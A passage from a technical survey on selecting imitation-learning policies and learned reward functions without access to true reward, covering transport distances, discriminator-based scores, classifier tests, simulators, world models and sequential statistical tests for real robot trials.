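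**Time order.** The Wasserstein distance ignores the order in which an episode's states are visited. An agent that visits 4, 2 and 0 has a distance of 0 from an expert that visits 0, 2 and 4. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) constructs a similar case, in which an agent that goes round a course in the wrong direction earns the same transport-based reward as one that goes round correctly. This confusion is less likely when states include velocities or record progress, such as whether a drawer is already open. Another option is to compare pairs of consecutive states, which show the direction of movement.

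Dynamic time warping keeps the states in order but lets many agent states match the same demonstration state, so Huey and colleagues show that an agent stuck at the second step of a task can score as well as one that finishes it. Restricting matches to similar times in the two episodes assumes that both run at about the same speed. If they don't, a slow agent that never reaches the later steps can outscore one that completes the task. Huey and colleagues propose a reward that estimates the probability that the agent has passed through all the demonstrated steps in order. They use this reward to train policies, not to choose between finished ones.

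### Little recent work on selection

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 use transport or any other distance between state distributions to choose a policy. Zhu and colleagues' survey organises the field by the role transport plays, such as reward signal, regulariser or constraint on updates, and has no category for policy selection. Kim and colleagues cite the Hussenot study but compare RACE only with other scores that need no rollouts. *MIMIC-D* (2025), which trains several robots to coordinate, measures the Wasserstein distance between generated and expert trajectories. It treats each whole trajectory as one point, which preserves time order, but uses the distance to compare finished methods, not to tune them.

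One likely reason is that rollouts usually come with a success signal, either from the person who resets the robot or from the simulator. State divergence is most useful without such a signal, for example when robots run unattended or when the goal is a style of movement with no clear point of success.

Similar scores are used to detect failures while a robot runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies RND to the policy's image embeddings and treats consecutive unfamiliar observations as a sign that the robot may fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Rewind-IL* (2026) compare RND with other detectors.

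*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a selection score with FLOAT, a failure detector built to call for human help. FLOAT computes the transport cost between the embeddings of the current rollout and those of each demonstration, and raises an alarm if the smallest cost exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. On four real tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel, its accuracy averaged nearly 95%, with failures and successes weighted equally.

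A detector that accurate could in principle rank policies by the share of rollouts that raise no alarm. If it judged 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly, a policy with a true success rate of 60% would raise no alarm in 59% of rollouts, and one with a rate of 70% would raise none in 68%, so the ranking would still be correct. This assumes that the detector is equally accurate for both policies, which is doubtful because FLOAT relies on each policy's own embeddings. Someone also has to label successful rollouts to set the threshold. Yu and colleagues used 30 rollouts for this in each round of testing, but watching 30 rollouts of every candidate already gives a direct estimate of each one's success rate.

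## Discriminator outputs and learned reward as scores

Adversarial imitation trains the agent to maximize a learned reward, and the sum of that reward, called the imitation return, seems like an ideal score for choosing a policy. Some results seem to support using it. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), the recovered reward closely resembled the true one over 150 HalfCheetah trajectories, and *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) reports a positive correlation on a similar running task.

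Both of those checks applied a single finished reward function to many trajectories. Adversarial runs, however, each have a different reward function. Hussenot and colleagues found that choosing between such runs by imitation return usually gave worse policies than choosing by action error.

### The scale problem

Let p_E be how often the expert visits a given state–action pair, and p_π how often the agent does. If half the discriminator's training examples come from each, its best output D for that pair maximises p_E·ln D + p_π·ln(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), and so

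D = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

This result comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the adversarial training that GAIL adapts. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the two densities are equal and D is 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

Orsini and colleagues compared three common ways to turn the discriminator's output D into a reward: ln D, −ln(1 − D) and ln D − ln(1 − D). At D = 1/2, these rewards equal −0.693, +0.693 and 0 per step. The table also includes a poor imitator on a task with two situations. The expert spends half its time in each, while the imitator spends 90% of its time in one and 10% in the other. The best discriminator for this imitator outputs 0.36 in the situation the imitator visits too often and 0.83 in the other.

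| Average return over 1,000 steps | ln D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator, best discriminator | −693 | +693 | 0 |
| Poor imitator, best discriminator | −945 | +577 | −368 |
| Poor imitator, discriminator that always outputs 1/2 | −693 | +693 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the perfect imitator has the higher total in every column. This holds whenever all episodes have the same length, because no policy's average return against its own best discriminator can exceed the totals in the first row. Imitation return would therefore be a sound score if every run used the same reward formula, had a perfect discriminator and produced episodes of equal length.

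Scores in different columns can't be meaningfully compared because they come from different reward formulas. The poor imitator's 577 in one column is higher than the perfect imitator's −693 or 0 in the others. Subtracting the perfect imitator's score from each column doesn't help much, since the same poor policy then falls short by 252, 116 or 368. This matters in practice because the reward formula is often one of the hyperparameters being tuned, as it was in Hussenot and colleagues' study. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a formula with another scale, under which a perfect imitator would score 250 over 1,000 steps.

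### Every run has a different discriminator

Even when two runs use the same formula, their discriminators differ because each is trained against its own policy and retrained as that policy changes. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) describes the same problem in image generation.

Many implementations don't train the discriminator against the current policy. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) cut the amount of interaction needed by a factor of about ten, partly by training the discriminator on a replay buffer, which stores behaviour from the whole run. Suppose the final policy is perfect, half the buffer looks like the expert, and the other half is early behaviour in states the expert never visits. The best discriminator then outputs 2/3 on the expert's states, and the final policy scores 1,099 over 1,000 steps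 under −ln(1 − D), instead of the 693 it would score if the discriminator were trained against the current policy. If the run learned more slowly, so that only a quarter of the buffer looks like the expert, the same policy would score 1,609. Orsini and colleagues found that the largest buffers worked best for training the discriminator, so a well-tuned agent's score is likely to have this bias.

### Weak and strong discriminators

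In the last row of the table, a useless discriminator gives a poor policy a perfect score. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) reports something close to this. It describes an agent trained with GAIL to play Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. Training was numerically stable. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, where guessing gives 0.693, and its accuracy was 55–60%. The agent played badly, even though it looks like a near-perfect imitator on those numbers alone. It hovered passively near the centre, and a fifth of episodes ended with a peg in a goal.

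Sohm and colleagues then varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator consistently rated shorter distances as better, as an expert would, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. They caution that this may not explain the poor play, because the agent and the expert also moved at very different speeds. The agent commanded the maximum of 1 m/s on 99.65% of steps, while the expert's commands stayed within 0.2 m/s. A rule based on speed alone should have separated them almost perfectly, so the near-chance accuracy probably reflects a weak discriminator. This may be partly because its training paused whenever its accuracy on the agent's steps passed 75%.

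A discriminator can also be too strong. With few demonstrations, a flexible network can memorise them and give a low D to everything else, including good behaviour. A good policy scored by such a discriminator can get a lower score than a poor policy scored by a weak one.

Researchers control the discriminator's strength through its learning rate and regularisers, which limit how sharply it can separate expert data from the policy's data. Orsini and colleagues tested one regulariser that directly rewards outputs near 1/2. These settings are usually among the hyperparameters being chosen, so imitation return partly reflects the settings.

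### Episode length

Extra steps can only raise an episode's total reward under −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, and can only lower it under ln D, which is never positive. Under ln D, a perfect imitator that runs for 1,000 steps scores −693, because D is 0.5 at every step. An agent that falls over after 100 steps scores higher, at −230, even if D is 0.1 at every step.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the opposite bias with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from start to middle to goal. The agent goes to the middle, steps back to the start, and then repeats the expert's route. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for moving from start to middle, 2/3 for reaching the goal, and 0 for stepping back, which the expert never does. Under −ln(1 − D), the expert's route earns 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79 and the agent's detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48. (The paper's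 own figures of 0.3 and 0.477 for the two rewards use base-10 logarithms.)

This bias can produce good behaviour without any imitation. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5 and used ln D as the reward. On simple grid tasks that end only at the goal, agents still learned to reach it, because that was the only way to stop losing reward. The two tasks in *DERAIL* (2020) can reveal when success comes from this bias. They are identical except that every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards short or long episodes does well on only one of them.

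Averaging the reward per step removes the effect of length, but an agent that hops perfectly and then falls can keep a good average. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other, which effectively makes all episodes equally long. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the reward −ln(1 − D) had a large advantage on tasks where better behaviour meant longer episodes, which disappeared once they added the absorbing state. However, the method doesn't distinguish between endings. In Jena and colleagues' tests, agents trained with it learned poor policies when touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode.

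### A fresh classifier for each finalist

The problems with scale and training history go away if one discards the training discriminators and trains a new classifier, of the same design, for each finalist. This is the classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed and proposed for judging image generators. Applied to policies, it has five steps:

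1. Collect equal numbers of steps from the demonstrations and from the finalist's rollouts, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Divide both sets into a training part and a test part, keeping each episode whole.
3. Train the classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part. The closer this is to 50%, the better the imitation.
5. Check whether the accuracy could be chance. For n independent test examples from identical distributions, it is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

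With 1,000 independent test examples, a classifier accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for statistical power gives a 94% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 examples, but only 26% with 100. Successive steps of a rollout are far from independent, so 1,000 steps from five episodes may provide little more information than five independent examples. In that case, a test that assumes independence will find significant differences too often.

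*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises the classifier two-sample test for needing extra data, since the examples used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it. Accuracy also discards information, because it counts a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead, which approximates the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test when both distributions are known. The classifier's loss on held-out examples also uses these probabilities and is a simple score for ranking policies.

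The main requirements are therefore rollouts and held-out demonstrations. Training the classifier on the same demonstrations as the policy, and keeping the held-out ones for the test, may reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (2018) compared training the classifier on reused data with training it on held-out data, using images of clothing, and got very similar scores, though nobody seems to have checked this for policies.

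A more serious problem is saturation. If the demonstrator's hand trembles but the policies' outputs don't, a classifier that sees actions can reach nearly 100% accuracy for every finalist, and the scores can no longer be used to rank them. Leaving out the actions or using a simpler classifier may help, but the experimenter has to decide this before seeing the scores. State divergence is less prone to saturation because it keeps growing as the states move further apart.

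The classifier also weights every step equally. If a policy differs from the expert on only 5 steps in 1,000, even a perfect classifier reaches 50.25% accuracy, although those steps may be where the gripper misses the cup. The classifier may also be biased towards some algorithms. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020), a similar learned score rated an adversarially trained image generator above two models trained in other ways, possibly because the generator's training objective was closer to the score. A fresh classifier could rate adversarial imitation above behavioural cloning for the same reason.

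### One frozen classifier for all candidates

Another option is to score every candidate with the same frozen classifier, which puts all the scores on one scale. The classifier shouldn't be a discriminator from one of the runs, because that run's policy was trained to fool it, and the discriminator may be unreliable on behaviour it never saw in training. *Generative Adversarial Forests for Better Conditioned Adversarial Learning* (2018) scored image generators with one another's discriminators, but judged the comparison unfair to one type of model whose discriminator was too closely fitted to its own generator.

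A safer version is to train one classifier to separate the demonstrations from a pool with the same number of rollouts from each candidate. This needs only one training run, but adding a candidate means retraining the classifier and rescoring every candidate.

The highest score can still go to the wrong policy. In the earlier task with two situations, a pool of four candidates might contain one that copies the expert, two that always stay in situation X, and one that always stays in Y. The pool spends 62.5% of its time in X, so the best classifier outputs 0.44 there and 0.57 in Y. The perfect copy averages 0.51, while the policy that never visits X averages 0.57. Y scores higher only because the other candidates spend so little time there. The demonstrations also average 0.51, so it is better to pick the candidate whose score is closest to theirs than the one with the highest score. A policy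 with the wrong mix of good and bad steps could still match that average by accident.

### The ratio of agent to expert reward

Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, also use the demonstrations as a reference, but they reuse the discriminator from training. They use "blind model selection" to mean choosing a checkpoint from a training run without seeing the true reward.

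Their discriminator is unusual in that it predicts whether an agent can get from one state to another in a single step. It trains on the agent's own transitions, with random pairs of states and reversed transitions as negative examples. After each step, the reward is the sum of these predictions over all the states in the one available demonstration. The agent therefore earns reward for being one step away from a state the expert visited.

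On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the total of this reward rose and then fell during training, while the true return did not follow that pattern. Chiang and colleagues attribute the fall to the discriminator becoming more accurate and so less generous. They divide it out:

relative return = agent's total learned reward / expert's total learned reward

Both totals use the same discriminator at the same moment. If it underestimates every reward by 20%, the ratio doesn't change.

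They tested this on five simulated bodies with five seeds each and trained for three million steps. The table shows how much true return each method lost by choosing a checkpoint blindly instead of by true return. CFIL and f-IRL are two other adversarial methods.

| Task | Chiang and colleagues' method, relative return | CFIL, policy loss | PWIL, Wasserstein distance | f-IRL, policy loss | Cloning, policy loss |
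|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2% | 7% | 17% | 27% | 75% |
| Hopper | 4% | 4% | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| Ant | 3% | 3% | 13% | 18% | 73% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 3% | 18% | – | 18% |
| Walker2d | 3% | 50% | 45% | 92% | 45% |

The comparison changes both the agents and the score, so the excellent result of losing only 2% to 4% may not be due to the score alone. Chiang and colleagues' agents reached expert level and trained stably, so many of their checkpoints may have been nearly as good as the best one. The results don't include the last checkpoint as a baseline or test relative return on another method's agents. Policy loss is also a weak baseline, and some of the large percentage losses mean little. Cloning's best HalfCheetah checkpoints averaged a return of 211, while the expert earned 15,251, so losing 75% of 211 hardly matters. The experiment only chose checkpoints within a run, so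 it doesn't show that relative return can compare configurations.

Applying the ratio to an ordinary GAIL discriminator takes almost no extra work, since it only requires scoring the demonstrations too. With −ln(1 − D) as the reward, the poor imitator in the earlier example scores 577 and the expert 1,117, a ratio of 0.52, compared with 1 for a perfect imitator. But the ratio works only if the reward is positive. Under ln D, the poor imitator's ratio is −945/−606 = 1.56, higher than a perfect imitator's, and under ln D − ln(1 − D) a perfect imitator's ratio is 0/0.

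The ratio doesn't correct for episode length either. The detour in Kostrikov and colleagues' example has a ratio of 2.48/1.79 = 1.39, so it scores higher than the expert. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 gives every policy a ratio of 1 if episodes are equally long. A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations inflates the expert's total but not the agent's, so the errors don't cancel. Held-out demonstrations would avoid that problem, but someone with a single demonstration can't hold one out.

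### Work since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested relative return on other algorithms. In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) plot the learned rewards of the expert and the agent over the course of training. With ten demonstrations, the curves settled at steady, similar values on tasks such as HalfCheetah and Ant. They treat this as a sign of stable training and don't use it to choose a policy.

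In the closest successor, Chirra and colleagues used a language model to propose 200 formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They trained an agent with each formula on a simple version of the arcade game Space Invaders, then ranked the formulas by the Wasserstein distance between the agent's rollouts and the demonstrations, rather than by learned reward. Compared with GAIL's formula, the top-ranked formula reduced that distance by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. It also earned a higher average return than GAIL's formula on simulated bodies and on other arcade games not used in the search.

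## When some reward is available: similar tasks, simulators and a few trials

Some projects have no reward to train on but can still measure true performance on a similar task, in a simulator, or in a few dozen real trials that a person watches. Copying settings from a similar task relies on the same settings suiting both tasks. Choosing them in a simulator relies on policies ranking the same way there as in the real environment. Real trials don't require either assumption, but the results of so few are very noisy.

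### Settings tuned on other tasks

Hussenot and colleagues also tested how well hyperparameters transfer between tasks in the study that introduced state divergence as a selection score. Their simulated practitioners chose the configuration with the highest average normalised return on one or more source tasks, then used it on a target task. They used state divergence on the target task to decide when to stop training, because copying the best stopping time from the source tasks almost always did worse than not stopping early.

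The table gives normalised returns for settings tuned on a single task. The first two rows are averages over all entries in the published matrices.

| Tuned on → tested on | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task (9 cases) | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| A different task (72 pairs) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Hopper → Hopper | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Hopper → Humanoid | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
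| Hopper → door | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid → Hopper | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.07 |

Adversarial imitation with hyperparameters tuned on Hopper beats the demonstrator on that task but almost completely fails on Humanoid and on opening a door. Cloning's performance drops the least when hyperparameters are transferred, as Hussenot and colleagues expected because the algorithm is much simpler. PWIL still scored higher on average with hyperparameters transferred between the five Gym tasks, at 0.79 against 0.61 for cloning.

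The drop from the first row to the second probably overstates how much the best settings differ between tasks, because only the first row's scores are raised by luck in the selected runs. Hussenot and colleagues name both this randomness and real differences in the settings that tasks need as possible causes of the drop.

Settings generally carry over better from hard tasks to easy ones than the other way round. Adversarial settings tuned on carrying an object to a target, the hardest of the hand tasks, scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on the other three. In the opposite direction the scores were 0.22 to 0.37. There are exceptions, since adversarial settings tuned on Humanoid reached only 0.23 on Ant. Cloning settings tuned on the Gym tasks also worked well on most of the hand tasks, while those tuned on the hand tasks did badly on Gym. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction, but its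 matrix and caption support this one.)

Using more source tasks helped consistently, but selecting by state divergence on the target task gave better policies than transfer from all the other tasks in the same suite. The advantage of transfer is that it needs only one training run on the new task, while a search needs 25. It therefore makes most sense when training takes a lot of time or compute, or for deciding which range of settings to search.

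Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) trained two related agents on 26 Atari games, about 108,000 runs in all, and checked whether the best values of 12 hyperparameters stayed the best. The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but they mostly didn't carry over to training that was 100 times longer, and they didn't carry over from game to game. For example, the ranking of batch sizes on Kangaroo was roughly the reverse of that on Gopher.

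They measured consistency by taking the difference between each value's best and worst ranks across the settings compared, dividing it by the largest possible difference, and averaging over the values. The inconsistency was greatest across games, but the comparison is uneven because each value has many more chances to get an unusual rank with 26 games than with two agents. The effect of longer training may matter for imitation too. Hyperparameters chosen with 50 demonstrations could be wrong for 500, although nobody seems to have tested this on the same scale.

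### Simulators built from data

A simulator can test a configuration by training an agent inside it, or test a finished policy by running it there. Coblin, Wang and colleagues took the first approach in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026), working with a municipal water treatment plant that had no simulator. They built models of the plant from a week of sensor recordings, trained a prediction agent in each model with a range of learning rates, and compared the resulting rankings of learning rates with those from later recordings. Models that looked up similar recorded moments and replayed what came next generally recovered the right ranking. Neural network models did poorly, and their simulated readings often collapsed after 50 to 100 steps.

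That agent only predicted sensor readings and never acted on the plant, which is easier than controlling a robot. A look-up model built from expert demonstrations would also contain few examples of what happens after a mistake, which is where policies differ most.

Most recent robotics work takes the second approach. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned the workspace and objects with a phone to produce photorealistic images from any angle. They matched the colours to those of the robot's cameras and fitted the stiffness of soft objects to a video of a person handling them. Then they ran checkpoints of four kinds of policy from the same starting positions in the simulator and on the real arm.

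Simulated and real success rates had Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 on the three tasks. Without the colour matching, the correlation for pushing a T-shaped block fell from 0.92 to 0.53. With a general-purpose simulator, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.65 on the two tasks it could run.

Success in simulation also rose and fell with real success during training. When Diffusion Policy learned to pack a plush toy, success peaked at 5,000 updates and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the arm. But the high correlations pool early and late checkpoints from several algorithms, so they are less informative about how well the simulator can choose between good policies. The MMRV was between 0.08 and 0.17, so some of the ranking errors were sizeable.

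Ready-made simulators are less dependable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three of them with a real arm, using five large pretrained policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers ranked the policies separately under changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording and the objects. One simulator, SIMPLER, didn't support new objects.

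| Simulator | Average ρ with the real ranking | Times it ranked the best policy first |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 2 of 3 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 3 of 4 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 3 of 4 |

The simulators differ considerably in their correlations but hardly at all in which policies they pick. Always choosing π0.5 would also have been right three times out of four, so the study is weak evidence that any of these simulators helps to find the best policy. Some of the disagreement may come from the real results, which included only five rollouts for each combination of policy, task and type of change, or about 45 per policy in each ranking.

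Fine-tuning the policies briefly on data from REALM raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because its unfamiliar images no longer caused the policies to make mistakes. But too much fine-tuning can hide how well a policy generalises. Someone choosing between 20 checkpoints would also have to fine-tune all 20, and would then be testing slightly different policies from the ones they meant to deploy.

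Agreement also depends on the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated picking and 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots in many places. Opening and closing tasks had fewer real episodes, and their correlations were positive but much less certain.

### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces a simulator's physics with a video generator. It predicts the camera images that would follow each action, the policy responds to those images, and a person or a vision-language model judges whether the video shows a success. *RoboWorld* (2026) used this method to reproduce RoboArena's ranking of eight policies with a rank correlation of 0.97, using the equivalent of 100 hours of computation on one data-centre chip.

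Policies from different developers often differ by large margins, so ranking them is easier than choosing between checkpoints. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the selection problem because it compares intermediate and final checkpoints of four imitation policies on four real tasks. It finds strong positive correlations between scores in the world model and scores on the robot, with the world model's scores slightly higher. The test used only starting positions like those in the world model's training data.

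The worst errors are invented successes. In an experiment in *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline predictions often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The straight line that best fits those results is

predicted success = 0.087 + 0.919 × true success

so a policy that never succeeds would score about 9%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. A steady shift like this wouldn't change a ranking, but individual predictions were off by 13 percentage points on average, which easily could. Extra training on such cases cut the average error to 7 points. (The true outcomes came from a physics simulator, not a robot.)

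The video generator's own settings can change which policy ranks highest. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five world models on three policies. When the generators used only two sampling steps to save time, the ones trained purely to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real ranking. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A sensible check is to first run a few policies with known real results through the simulator, including at least one that performs badly.

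### What a few real trials can show

If a policy's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). This table gives this error in percentage points for p = 50%.

| Trials per policy | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 50 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 |
| 500 | 2 | 3 |

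With ten trials each, a lead of 20 points is therefore less than one standard error.

Picking the highest score adds a second problem. Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed exactly half the time and each gets ten trials. The best score will be about 74% on average, and there is an 85% chance that at least one checkpoint succeeds in seven trials or more. Nothing distinguishes the winner from the others, and its next ten trials will average 50%. Anyone who wants to know how good the winner is has to run fresh trials and ignore the ones that selected it. (Papers that report their best checkpoint's score as the method's result have the same bias.)

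If one of the ten checkpoints succeeds 70% of the time and the other nine 50%, this test picks the best one only 43% of the time. Dividing the same 100 trials among fewer candidates raises that chance, provided the best one is still among them. It rises to 74% with five candidates and 20 trials each, and to about 92% with three candidates and 33 trials each.

A proxy score can supply that shortlist. When Kim and colleagues used RACE on held-out demonstrations to rank 12 simulated checkpoints, the best checkpoint came first in 44% of runs, in the top three in 75% and in the top five in 95%. With validation loss, the figures were 31%, 59% and 75%. Multiplying RACE's top-three and top-five rates by the chances above gives a success probability of roughly 70% for either shortlist size. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of checkpoints and RACE's settings were specific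 to each task. It still suggests that a proxy can be very useful for choosing a shortlist even when it is too unreliable to make the final choice.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

An ordinary significance test requires the experimenter to fix the number of trials in advance. Running ten more because the result was nearly significant makes a false alarm more likely. If the experimenter tests the data at five evenly spaced points, a nominal 5% false alarm rate becomes about 14%.

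Sequential tests let an experimenter check the results repeatedly during an experiment. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP, which compares two policies by success or failure. The experimenter chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, the software calculates, for each possible number of trials, how likely every pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It marks as many pairs as it can as stopping points while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within a limit. That limit rises in equal steps and reaches the chosen error rate at the maximum number of trials. After each trial, the experimenter looks up the current pair of counts and stops if it is marked.

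One test compared two checkpoints from the same run on folding a towel. Over 50 trials each, the checkpoint after 10,000 updates succeeded 56% of the time and the one after 80,000 succeeded 92%, though their action errors on held-out demonstrations differed by just 16%. STEP needed only 19 trials of each to distinguish them, or 23 when the limit was set at 500. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. STEP could not distinguish two other policies that succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that doing so reliably would require a limit of about 500 trials per policy.

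A newer test accepts partial credit. N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, keeps a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, both between 0 and 1,

X is multiplied by 1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀)

The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The experimenter declares the new policy better once X reaches 20, and at this stake eight wins in a row are enough. If the new policy is no better, X can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the experiment runs.

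With partial credit, trials in which both policies fail can still help compare them. If the new policy completes six of eight subtasks and the old one completes two, X rises by a quarter. On five real tasks, a fixed design would have taken 500 trials, STEP took 376 using success alone, and N-SCORE took 286 using partial credit. But a policy can make more progress and still finish less often. The block-sorting policy that nearly always arranged the blocks but rarely finished the task would have earned a lot of partial credit.

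The same rule could handle human comparisons when a task has no clear point of success. A person watches one rollout of each policy without knowing which is which, and gives 1 to the better one and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to both for a tie. The test then checks whether people prefer the new policy more often than the old one.

These guarantees assume that trials are independent and that conditions don't drift. Alternating between policies helps, since otherwise fading daylight or a worn gripper would lower the results of whichever policy was tested last. With more than two policies, one can test every pair at a stricter significance level. Three finalists make three pairs, but ten candidates make 45, each of which has to be tested at about the 0.1% level to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

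Choosing a policy doesn't require a statistically significant result. If the two best policies are still close when the trials run out, it is reasonable to pick the one that scored higher, because the difference between them is probably small. Significance matters for the stronger claim that one configuration is better than another.

### A procedure that combines the steps

Suppose a search has produced 25 training runs and there is time for about 150 real rollouts. Settings borrowed from other tasks, ideally ones at least as hard as the new task, can help to choose the range of that search. The rest of the work has four steps.

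1. Discard broken runs. Look for action errors far above those of similar runs, and check the data and settings behind them. Then start each plausible policy two or three times, stopping as soon as it moves, to catch the ones that never leave the rest position.

2. Shortlist three to five policies by a proxy score whose settings were fixed beforehand. If the robot can run unattended and its recorded states include the objects, use state divergence. If it can't, use a corrected action-error score, or a simulator that has ranked known policies correctly. Compare only scores that share a scale, and avoid filling the list with neighbouring checkpoints from one run. Add the last checkpoint of the default configuration whatever its score, so that the trials also show whether the search achieved anything.

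3. Spend about 100 rollouts on the finalists. Use the same starting positions for all of them, alternate between them, and write down what counts as success before the first trial. A sequential test can drop a clearly inferior policy early and free its remaining trials for the others.

4. Test the winner in 50 fresh rollouts and report only that result, which has a standard error of about 7 points. This is necessary after a sequential test too, because a comparison that stops as soon as one policy is far enough ahead tends to exaggerate its lead. The new rate will usually be lower than the one that won the selection. That is no reason to switch to the runner-up, whose earlier score was probably lucky as well and would need its own fresh trials.

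## Choosing between learned reward functions

Some projects need a reward function as well as a policy, for example to train a different robot on the same task or to retrain after the environment changes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Other methods learn one from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two clips of behaviour or two chatbot answers. Different hyperparameters produce different reward functions, which have to be compared without the true reward. This is harder than choosing a policy, because a reward function has to work for training new policies, which may reach states that nobody demonstrated or compared.

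### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) points out that infinitely many reward functions are compatible with any set of demonstrations. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. The following example adds numbers to a case from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

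An agent can move between states A, B and C or stay where it is. The true reward is 2 for each step that ends in A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the best policy is to go to A and stay there. A swapped reward of 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C leads to the same policy, and a demonstrator who always goes to A fits both rewards equally well. The two rewards lead to different behavior only when something blocks A. The user then wants the agent in B, but an agent trained on the swapped reward goes to C, the worst state.

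Other rewards look completely different from the true one but always lead to the same best policy. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds a state's potential to the return when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Over a long episode, this leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the policy can't change. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 10 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C, shaping changes every reward in the table. Each cell gives the true reward, then the shaped reward.

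| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 1 | 1 → 9 | 0 → 17 |
| B | 2 → −9 | 1 → −1 | 0 → 7 |
| C | 2 → −19 | 1 → −11 | 0 → −3 |

Under the shaped reward, staying in A forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, while moving from A to C and staying there earns 17 − 27 = −10, even though moving to C always earns the most immediate reward. If something blocks A, the agent still prefers B. Across the nine moves, the Pearson correlation with the true reward is −0.62 for the shaped reward and +0.50 for the swapped reward. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore favour the swapped reward, which can fail.

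### Held-out data and complexity penalties

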